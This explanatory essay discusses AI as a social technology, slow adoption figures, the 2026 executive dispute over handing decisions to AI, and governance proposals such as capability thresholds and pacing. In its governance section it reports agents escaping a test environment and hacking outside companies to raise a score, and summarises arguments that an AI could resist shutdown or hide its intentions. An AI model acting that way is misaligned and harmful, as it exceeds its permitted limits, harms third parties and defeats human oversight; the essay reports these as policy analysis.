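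In Hayek's example, the price of tin reduced thousands of facts about mines and factories to one number. An election reduces millions of opinions to a result, and a census puts families into categories. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy", a computing term for compression that permanently discards some of the original. A language model compresses an enormous amount of human writing in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and on the ratings workers gave the chatbot's answers.

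Every summary leaves something out, and sometimes the omission matters a great deal. Before 2008, central banks followed a few figures that made the economy look stable while problems grew in the housing market. A language model makes most of its mistakes where its training text had few examples. It may explain a rare illness badly in the same confident tone it uses to explain a common one well.

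Summaries also create winners and losers. Farrell and Shalizi retell a story from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants began to sort grain into broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with poor so that the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to argue with what looked like a technical standard. The same could happen to people whom an AI system sorts into categories for loans or benefits.

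Farrell and Shalizi use this view to criticize the idea that AI could replace a civil service by carrying out its leaders' orders perfectly. One of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing so many experts might endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because general AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

They reply that officials do more than follow orders, because orders conflict. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, which gave jobs to the unemployed, was supposed to both help people immediately and revive the economy. Suppose one project creates 1,000 jobs now and none later, while another creates 300 now and 1,200 in two years. If a future job counts for half as much as a present one, the first project scores higher, by 1,000 to 900. If it counts for 0.6, the second scores higher, by 1,020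 to 1,000. A computer can do this calculation, but someone has to choose how much a future job counts, and an unemployed man with hungry children may choose a different number from the Treasury.

The comparison with markets and libraries no longer covers what some systems built on large models do. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this, though they allowed that other kinds of system might one day be different. By 2026 developers had built systems on top of large models that worked for hours towards a goal, used tools and corrected their own errors.

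The comparison with a bureaucracy holds up better, since a ministry also contains agents, its clerks. Farrell and Shalizi may still be too sure that AI will not make trade-offs better than groups of people do. A system that applied the same weights to every case might be fairer than a group of tired officials who disagree with one another. But it would be fairer only by the standard of whoever chose the weights, which is Farrell and Shalizi's main point.

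### Why institutions change more slowly than machines

If AI resembles earlier social technologies, its effects may also take a long time to arrive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for this in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They counted electricity as a normal technology too, so they did not use "normal" to mean unimportant. Farrell's newsletter piece *Understanding AI as a social technology* discusses the essay alongside *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI outgrows human control within a few years.

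They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations then change how they work. In slides on the argument, Narayanan gives an example from software. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with it are early users. In the last stage, which has hardly begun, everyone could have programs made for them personally. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives a similar example. A company can build a legal research tool on a new model fairly quickly, but it then has to persuade law firms to adopt it.

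Each stage moves at its own speed. Factories in the late nineteenth century used one big steam engine to drive every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when factories put a small motor on each machine, arranged the machines in the order of the work, and retrained their staff.

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly is that mistakes matter more in a hospital than on a laptop. Their example is a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests, but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. They also point out that many people use AI only a little. About 40% of American adults had tried generative AI by August 2024, but it helped with only between 0.5% and 3.5% of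 working hours. That estimate is two years old and surely too low now.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that social effects come from people and technology together, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. It does not claim to know what AI will do to society. The spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while AI-driven election manipulation did not happen in the way many had predicted. These cases count against the strong form of the prediction assumption, and against confident pessimists as much as confident optimists.

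Critics of the essay accept that change may be gradual but deny that this makes AI a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that gradual effects do not prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, because it needs no new wiring in the customer's building and can write the software that connects it to a company's records. Founders can organise a new firm around AI from the start, without having to persuade an old one to change.

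### What the figures for 2026 show

The pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor described is fairly easy to see in programming, where people adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but developers released only about 30% more software, and users did not download correspondingly more of it (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026).

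A simple example shows why releases can increase much less than code does. Suppose a new version of a program takes ten days. Writing the code takes 3.6 of them, and deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it take the other 6.4. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), it takes about 1.3 days. The whole job then takes 7.7 days, so the team can release 30% more versions a year. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could release only 56% more, because the other 6.4 days would remain.

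Code written quickly with AI can also cause trouble later. In a study first published in 2025, Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that hadn't. Output rose sharply after adoption but the gain soon faded, while the code stayed more complicated and had more potential faults. Newer models may write cleaner code, so this finding could already be out of date.

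Other businesses are changing more slowly. Figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok quoted in August 2026 show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same US Census Bureau question. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But new technologies often spread faster once they have caught on, and this measure counts every firm equally, whether it has four employees or forty thousand.

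Larger companies are adopting AI faster but not yet earning much from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, reported that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

Some other figures show rapid growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, to over $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. Customers who pay that much presumably expect some benefit. The revenue is compatible with the Census figures if a fairly small number of firms and people use AI very heavily.

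Progress in mathematics was faster still. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch had since removed or corrected faulty problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but those changes do not explain most of the difference.

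AI companies also report fast progress in using AI for their own research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work. These figures call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and the models have improved since.

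### Where intelligence was the missing part

These figures support the bottleneck assumption in some fields and count against it in others. In mathematics, intelligence seems to have been scarce. People agree on what a proof is, a computer can check one if somebody writes it in the right form, and mathematicians don't need permission to prove a theorem. Mathematics therefore meets Sarewitz and Nelson's requirements about as well as a vaccine does. So when machines became better at mathematics, results followed within months.

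Software is a mixed case. Code was scarce, and when AI supplied more of it, the delay moved to testing, approval and finding users. Better AI may well take over much of the testing. It is less clear how it would produce more users, since apps compete for people's limited time, and a company that releases many more of them may find that its customers still want about the same number.

AI adoption can be slow for reasons other than a lack of agreement or power. A hospital that rejects a sepsis program because it misses most cases needs a more intelligent program. A firm that doesn't use AI may be waiting for a reliable system, or its managers may not have got round to adopting one. The Census figures do not separate these reasons, so they show that adoption requires something more than today's AI, but not how much of that a better AI could provide.

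The figures also reflect the systems in use at the time, and a firm that answered a survey in the summer of 2026 may have been using a model from the year before. Electricity took decades to transform factories partly because people had to redesign each one. A machine that could do the redesigning might greatly shorten this process, or workers might refuse to go along with the changes. Nobody has observed such a machine in use, so adoption figures can't show which would happen.

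Slow adoption is also less reassuring about AI research than about most other work, because an AI company owns its computers, its staff want to use the tools, and it has no patients or defendants to protect. Its research could therefore speed up while four firms in five still don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that research has its own delays, since experiments need time and scarce computing power. But the company would not have to wait for other industries to adopt AI.

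## The dispute over handing decisions to AI, 2025–2026

Even if AI spreads slowly, an organisation that adopts it has to choose which decisions to leave to it. In autumn 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how far this should go. They used "handover" to mean transferring decisions about society, not only tasks, from people to AI systems. The usual argument for a handover is that AI should decide public matters once it does so better than people. Six researchers had warned in 2025 that people might also lose control of these decisions without anyone making that argument.

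### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. They argued that as AI replaces human work, this dependence shrinks and people lose the influence it gave them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or seeking power, if employers and governments keep choosing the cheaper option.

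Suppose that of every $100 people and firms spend, $60 comes from wages, so firms have a good reason to make what workers want. Then AI makes the economy ten times as large, but wages rise only to $100 out of $1,000. Workers can now buy more of anything that robots make cheaply, but when they bid against data centres for land or electricity, they have a tenth of the money instead of three-fifths. Firms also have less reason to make what workers want.

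Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) describes the same problem for states. Ball, a former White House adviser who leads a team on "strategic futures" at OpenAI, writes that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who would cooperate and workers who would pay tax. Autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could free them from both needs. When about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the police and soldiers did not shoot, but a government with robot police would not have had to worry about disobedience.

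Cultures have also needed people to keep them going. The Shakers, a Christian group that forbade its members to have sex, shrank from several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful today. If AI systems wrote, spread and acted on most ideas, an idea could do well even if it was bad for people. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, culture and the state affect one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, so voters cannot rely on the state to correct the economy.

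Pensioners are a counterexample. Few employers need their labour, but rich countries still spend a great deal on them because they vote and the law entitles them to a pension. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, while the people running an automated economy would have no reason to expect to become unemployed.

Norway is a harder case for this argument. After it found oil in 1969, its government could have relied much less on taxpayers, as several Gulf monarchies did, but it stayed a democracy. Its parliament dated from 1814, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives. But Norway still needed its people as nurses, teachers and soldiers, so it tests only part of the argument.

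Another objection is that a well-aligned AI would warn its user. A shopkeeper's AI could tell her that if every shop automates its buying, within ten years no shopkeeper will understand the trade. But it would also have to tell her that if she alone refuses, she will probably go out of business. Good advice might help the shopkeepers negotiate a common limit, but they would still have to agree on one.

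### Ball's lecture and Teslo's essay

Ball returned to the subject in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines run companies and governments. He said he despised this "silent consensus" and that people shared it because they thought the outcome was inevitable, whether or not they thought it was good.

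Ball argued against inevitability by pointing to how slowly AI has displaced people. He said that if someone had described today's AI to a believer five or ten years ago, the believer would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. This fits the figures on adoption, but Ball was guessing what other people would have predicted. Low unemployment is also weak evidence of what would happen if AI could do nearly every job. Ball accepted that he might be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned.

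In the Harvard Salient, a student publication, *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that Ball defended human control, which he called "human chauvinism", by arguing that people had built civilisation. It objects that he didn't explain why human control is worth having. That is a fair criticism, since founding a company doesn't give someone a permanent right to run it. Habermas's view that people who must live under a rule should settle it among themselves would have given Ball a better reason.

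In *Handing over humanity*, published on 11 November, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described what she had heard since moving to San Francisco three weeks earlier. A man at a large AI company told her he expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently, and he hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome", he said, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo asked what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

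One unnamed employee is weak evidence of what an industry believes, although Teslo reports that she heard such views often. She also names one defender, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo doubted that anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Because Alexander's statement is conditional, someone can agree with it and still oppose every handover that people could actually carry out.

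OpenAI published an essay based on Ball's lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own. By mid-November, a named critic had described the belief and a second writer had reported conversations about it, but neither had accused a particular company.

### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described a consensus "among some employees" that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

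"Among some employees" could mean ten people or a thousand. The headline also referred to surrendering human free will, which goes much further than surrendering some decisions. Someone who lets a navigation app choose the route has given up a decision, but few people would say he has lost his free will.

Mills also cited a several-year-old Anthropic presentation slide that had come out in a lawsuit, and reported that it described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, gives a longer version of the text and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. In that version, the words appear in brackets within a question about the company's vision for a better world over the next 5, 10 or 15 years. Kaplan may have been proposing the idea, joking about it or noting something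 colleagues had said. The slide shows that the idea was familiar inside the company, but not that the company adopted it.

Amodei's public statements are better evidence, but they are mixed. Mills reports that in February 2026 he told The New York Times that people would want to leave "life-critical" decisions to AI, though society would need time to adapt. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists.

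The most awkward passage for Amodei is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a possible future economy where AI systems hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He offered this as one possibility among several, and added that the systems' judgement could be derived from human values. Still, deciding which people deserve a reward is highly political, much like setting tax rates and benefits in a parliament.

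He answered the report within hours in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that handing governance to AI was a terrible idea. He wrote that defenders of autocracy had claimed for thousands of years that it made faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and he thought this objection applied equally to government by AI.

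He then distinguished governing from automating tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program. He thought automating tasks was often desirable but sometimes harmful. A company that let AI build the next AI too independently might lose control of it, and Anthropic had said earlier that month that it did not expect Claude to be able to do this safely without meaningful human supervision. Governments or companies might also slow some uses to give workers time to adapt, and people might want to keep doing some things themselves, even if they did them badly.

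An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills and Amodei contradict each other less than it seems, because Amodei was stating his own position, while Mills's sources were describing his colleagues. His post is not evidence of what those colleagues believe.

### Rivals who say similar things

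Other executives had already opposed such a handover. Altman said earlier in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a New York Times conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", almost the same words Amodei used. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with handing society over to AI. He was reacting to a mathematical breakthrough by Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.

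All of them had commercial reasons to take this position. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that its share price fell below its opening-day level on the day of the dispute. In her first report, she wrote that some AI leaders feared talk of handing decisions to AI would feed a public backlash. An executive who secretly favoured a handover would therefore have had good reason to deny it in the same words as one who sincerely opposed it.

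Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while selling products that automate as much as his do. He is right that the products are similar, but the accusation applies to Anthropic too, and it doesn't show that his rivals' slogans about human control are wrong.

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, that proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first was to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second was to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, in a post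 quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The first principle follows from OpenAI's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it was vastly beyond their understanding. If a perfectly honest and well-meaning AI proposed a 40,000-page tax reform, ministers could accept or reject it but could not judge it, so their only control would be to choose whether to trust the AI. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar worry that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

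Limiting AI's intelligence would help with that problem but not the one Kulveit and colleagues described. An AI that is no smarter than an average payroll clerk, but costs a hundredth as much, could still put most payroll clerks out of work. The democratic control Amodei wants might address the loss of jobs, since voters can tax and regulate, but they would still be voting on systems they could not understand. The two companies' positions are compatible, and people worried about both dangers would probably support both positions.

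OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control. This was a real change from 2021, when Altman had called the coming changes unstoppable. Such a promise is easy to make before a company has to keep it. In its favour, OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

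### From driving to choosing aims

Almost everyone in the dispute rejected handing decisions to AI, so the argument for doing it got less attention than it deserved. Mills reports that supporters start with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show AI drives more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less. The same reasoning then seems to apply to allocating resources, and finally to choosing society's aims.

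The first step is convincing. Suppose human drivers injure 20 people in every ten million trips and AI drivers injure 4. People agree that injuries are bad, the evidence comes from millions of trips, and a regulator can take a faulty model off the road. The passenger still chooses where to go. But the figures don't show that the government should ban human driving. American motorcyclists die more than twenty times as often per mile as people in cars, but no state has banned motorcycles, because many people think riders should be allowed to take that risk.

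Allocation is sometimes much like driving. A woman may want to give her husband a kidney but have the wrong blood type, while another couple has the reverse mismatch. A program that compares thousands of such couples can find swaps that no hospital coordinator would notice. Each patient in a swap gets a kidney, and any couple can refuse. AI should do this matching if it finds more swaps than people do.

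Suppose a hospital has one kidney from a donor who has died. One patient is 30, has waited a year and would gain about 20 years of life. Another is 62, has waited six years and would gain about 8. An AI might estimate the years gained far better than any doctor, but somebody still has to decide whether the extra years should count for more than the longer wait. Until then, the claim that AI allocates kidneys better is neither true nor false. American transplant officials considered ranking patients by the years of life they would gain, but dropped the plan after objections that it was unfair to older people.

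Letting AI choose the aims is different again, because people have no separate standard for judging its choice. If they judge it by the aims they already have, they are still setting the aims themselves, and if they judge it by the aims it chose, it will always pass. A car company can report on millions of trips, but nobody can compare millions of societies to see how well AI chose their aims.

Supporters can make a stronger reply based on moral progress. In 1750 many educated Europeans accepted slavery, and if a wiser mind had told them they were wrong, they should have listened. An AI might see equally serious errors of ours, and insisting on human control might prolong them.

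This is a good reason to want an AI that argues with people, but a weaker one to let it rule them. Abolitionists gave reasons that other people could examine, and an AI could do the same. Persuasion is slow, and enslaved people had to wait decades while others changed their minds. But a ruler with the power to overrule moral mistakes can also impose its own, and in 1750 most people who thought themselves wise were wrong about slavery.

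Handing the choice of aims to AI would also be hard to reverse. The journalist Ezra Klein made this point in a New York Times essay in October 2026 by asking Americans to imagine a red button. If they press it, China becomes the leading power, so far ahead that they can hardly understand what it is doing. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they can never take control back. Klein thinks the visions of AI's builders amount to much the same bargain, with AI in China's place.

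Someone who would refuse to press the button seems to value control for its own sake. But many Americans distrust China's government in particular and might doubt that the medicines would arrive, so asking them about Switzerland would be a fairer test. If they still refused, they would be agreeing with Amodei that legitimacy matters more than efficiency.

His "never" is stronger than it needs to be. In an epidemic, an AI that decided where to send vaccines might save many thousands of lives, and forbidding this in the name of self-determination would be strange. Amodei could answer that an elected government may delegate the job, as it does with interest rates, as long as it can take the job back. That answer is sensible, but it means legitimacy limits who may delegate and on what terms, not how much they may delegate.

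Voters could even choose to hand all decisions to AI. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person cannot use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. By the same reasoning, a majority could let AI make decisions only if it could later take them back. A permanent handover would also bind people not yet born at the time of the vote. Lovely makes a related distinction between individuals who hand over particular decisions and a few technologists who make that choice permanently for everyone.

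### Whether tasks can stay separate from government

Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, since driving a taxi is a task and writing a constitution is not. It is less clear for work such as deciding who qualifies for a disability benefit. An official applies rules that parliament made, which looks like a task, but someone who loses the benefit has been governed. Amodei recognises a similar problem in AI research. Writing the code for a new model is a task, but whoever or whatever does it may gain a great deal of power.

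The most serious objection is that competition could erode the distinction without anyone choosing to give it up. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company whose AI does its research, negotiates its contracts and decides its investments better than people do, even people assisted by AI. If the managers' involvement only slows the company down, they have a strong incentive to let the AI run it. If this happens in every industry, people lose control of the economy through a series of ordinary business decisions.

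Public offices are under pressure to save money, even though they don't compete for customers. Suppose an official decides 40 benefit claims a day, at 12 minutes each. Then AI starts drafting the decisions, the ministry cuts three-quarters of the staff, and she signs 160 a day at three minutes each. She agrees with the draft 99 times out of 100, partly because she has no time to do anything else. Eventually the ministry asks her to check only a sample. By then AI is arguably deciding who gets the benefit, although parliament has never voted to let it.

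After ten years of this, the ministry may have nobody left who can decide a difficult claim without AI. A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a LessWrong post, calls this danger atrophy, meaning that institutions stay "intact on paper" but lose the skill to take control back. Amodei's condition that democratic institutions remain in charge would then be met legally, but those institutions would have little actual control.

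Legislatures have started to use AI too. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* reports that a fifth of staff in American state legislatures were using it by the end of 2024, and another two-fifths were considering it. It also mentions a 2023 Brazilian law that AI wrote entirely. This was a Porto Alegre city ordinance about stolen water meters, which councillors passed before they learned that ChatGPT had drafted it. It did no evident harm, and the councillors could have read it as carefully as any other draft. The article's greater concern is that legislative offices will use AI mainly to turn party leaders' wishes into law. Members would then lose power to their leaders rather than to AI.

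Rules can sometimes restrain competition, however. A haulage company could deliver faster if its drivers worked sixteen hours a day, but European law generally limits them to nine hours at the wheel. The limit works because it applies to every company and a device in the cab records the hours. Governments could similarly require a person to make certain decisions, but an inspector would find it harder to tell whether an official had really considered a claim or only signed it. Such rules are also harder to enforce between countries, which have no common police force and may fear falling behind.

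Skills can survive automation if somebody pays for practice. Airline pilots let the autopilot do most of the flying, but their employers regularly send them to simulators to handle failures by hand. A ministry could make its officials decide one claim in twenty without seeing the AI's draft, then compare their decisions with the AI's, which would also show where the AI was going wrong. But this would cost money every year, and a minister looking for savings might well cut it, because claims would be decided just as quickly without it.

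## What the criticism implies for governing transformative AI

Popper's piecemeal reform depends on small steps, visible mistakes, and time to correct them. Some of the people most worried about AI think it can't be governed this way, because a single mistake could kill everyone.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argue that developers will get no second try at superintelligence. Developers can learn from a failure only while they can still switch the system off, and sooner or later they will build one that can stop them from doing so. Their safety methods will have to work on that system the first time, although they will have tested those methods only on weaker systems, which may have behaved well because they could not get away with misbehaving. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody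 can bring back for repairs.

Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. NASA had never landed anything on Mars before its two Viking probes landed in 1976, but its engineers understood gravity and rockets well enough to calculate most of what would happen. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody understands AI in this way. A system's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of numbers, not from code that developers write line by line, and no one can say with certainty why the system made a particular choice.

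The argument applies as much to Popper's piecemeal social engineering as to the utopian planning he attacked. Someone could take a hundred small, sensible steps and only later discover that one was irreversible.

This argument, though, depends on a sharp break between the systems developers can learn from and the first one they can't stop. If abilities grow gradually, some systems should try to evade control and fail. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes something close to this. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a security test. OpenAI paused training in response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that nobody was hurt but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take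 over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

People who want to rely on correction have to show that dangerous failures will appear in small versions first, and that companies will slow down when they see them, even when slowing down hurts the company. The July attack is some evidence for both. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that lessons from such failures won't apply to a much stronger system. They can argue that a system clever enough to win would hide its intentions until it could win. That may be true, but it makes their view hard to test, because good behaviour would then be almost no evidence that a system is safe.

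Wrongly allowing superintelligence could do more lasting harm than wrongly banning it. Under a needless ban, people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, but a later government could lift the ban, whereas no one could reverse human extinction. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and note that nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller. The 10% figure comes from guesses, whereas engineers can base a reactor's estimated failure rate partly on tests of its parts. But even if the figure is ten times too high, the remaining 1% is still well above the risks those regulators act on.

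### Too early to know, too late to change

Deciding when to intervene would be difficult even if no mistake were fatal. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm a technology does, too many of them depend on it for change to be easy.

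American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and refineries and car makers built their products around it. Public-health doctors had warned against it by 1925, but the United States only started removing it in the 1970s and finished, for cars, in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Part of the problem in such cases is that the people who foresee the harm lack the power to prevent it, so better foresight alone wouldn't have helped.

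Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose faults show quickly and cost little to correct, and to avoid depending too heavily on any of them. He recommended this instead of better forecasting. A benefits office that uses AI could follow his advice by keeping its officials in practice at deciding claims themselves.

Laws can become hard to change too. In September 2025, before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that nobody yet knew enough about the technology or its economics, and that early rules could lock in the wrong remedy for the wrong problem. He had opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, then supported its successor after a new kind of model impressed him. A writer for the legal site Lawfare similarly warns that the definitions of AI in many bills may not fit future models.

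But waiting to regulate is also risky, because a technology that hospitals and banks use every day can take decades to withdraw. A law is easier to undo, since a legislature can vote to repeal it. Ball's argument is therefore a better case for laws that expire unless renewed than for having no laws. Ball himself accepted some early measures, including whistleblower protections and a requirement that companies publish safety information, because these would help in almost any future.

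### Adapting as harms appear

People who take these difficulties seriously have proposed very different policies. It helps to compare the policies by what their supporters must know in advance, what those supporters could undo, and who decides.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, want governments to make society better at absorbing harm. They would put many defences where the harm would occur. For example, a language model can't identify a polite email as part of a fraud, but a mail filter can check the sender and the link. They also favour incident reporting and more money for defenders. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands because this concentrates power and one failure could then affect everyone.

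This policy requires the least knowledge in advance and leaves decisions with many separate bodies, so it fits Hayek's and Popper's arguments well. It also allows for imperfect defences. If one check stops 95% of attempts to make a biological weapon and a second check independently stops 95% of the rest, only one attempt in 400 gets through.

Real attackers make the checks less independent. Ball gives the example of a company that screens orders for synthetic genetic material longer than 50 units. A buyer could order pieces of 49 units from several companies and stitch them together. Ball would add layers, such as monitoring for outbreaks and making vaccines quickly. These would probably help against a human criminal, but they offer much less protection against a system that can look for gaps in every layer at once, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, adaptation fails completely.

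### Thresholds

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a threshold policy that would let developers pass each new level of AI ability only with sufficient safeguards. The company wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay from eight days earlier by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

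To compare models, OpenAI would use perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and n is the number of pieces. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means that on average it did as well as someone choosing blindly among four words. Lower perplexity is better.

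Comparing companies is harder. Suppose one company's software cuts a page into 50 long pieces and another's into 100 short ones. A perplexity of 16 on the long pieces is then as good as 4 on the short ones, because guessing among 16 options once is as hard as guessing among 4 twice. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admitted that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

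Perplexity is only a proxy for what matters, such as whether a system could deceive its developers, just as response times were only a proxy in New York's fire service. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold might also find other ways to make its models more capable.

OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put more weight on legislation. By Diario TI's account, he wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model's training or release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

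That wait is a small, reversible measure, and lawmakers could lengthen it if testers needed more time. Setting the threshold requires more foresight, because someone has to know which ability is dangerous before any system has it.

### Slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request is a sensible answer to Collingridge, since such tools are easier to build before AI development is moving fast.

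By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI training without stopping it. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could now learn from real systems. He wrote that studying the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

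Suppose the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, and a thorough investigation of an incident takes a year. By the time the investigators report, AI will be handling tasks eight times as long as when they started. If companies slow the doubling to every eight months, the tasks will be a little under three times as long, so the report will still describe an old system, but a much less outdated one.

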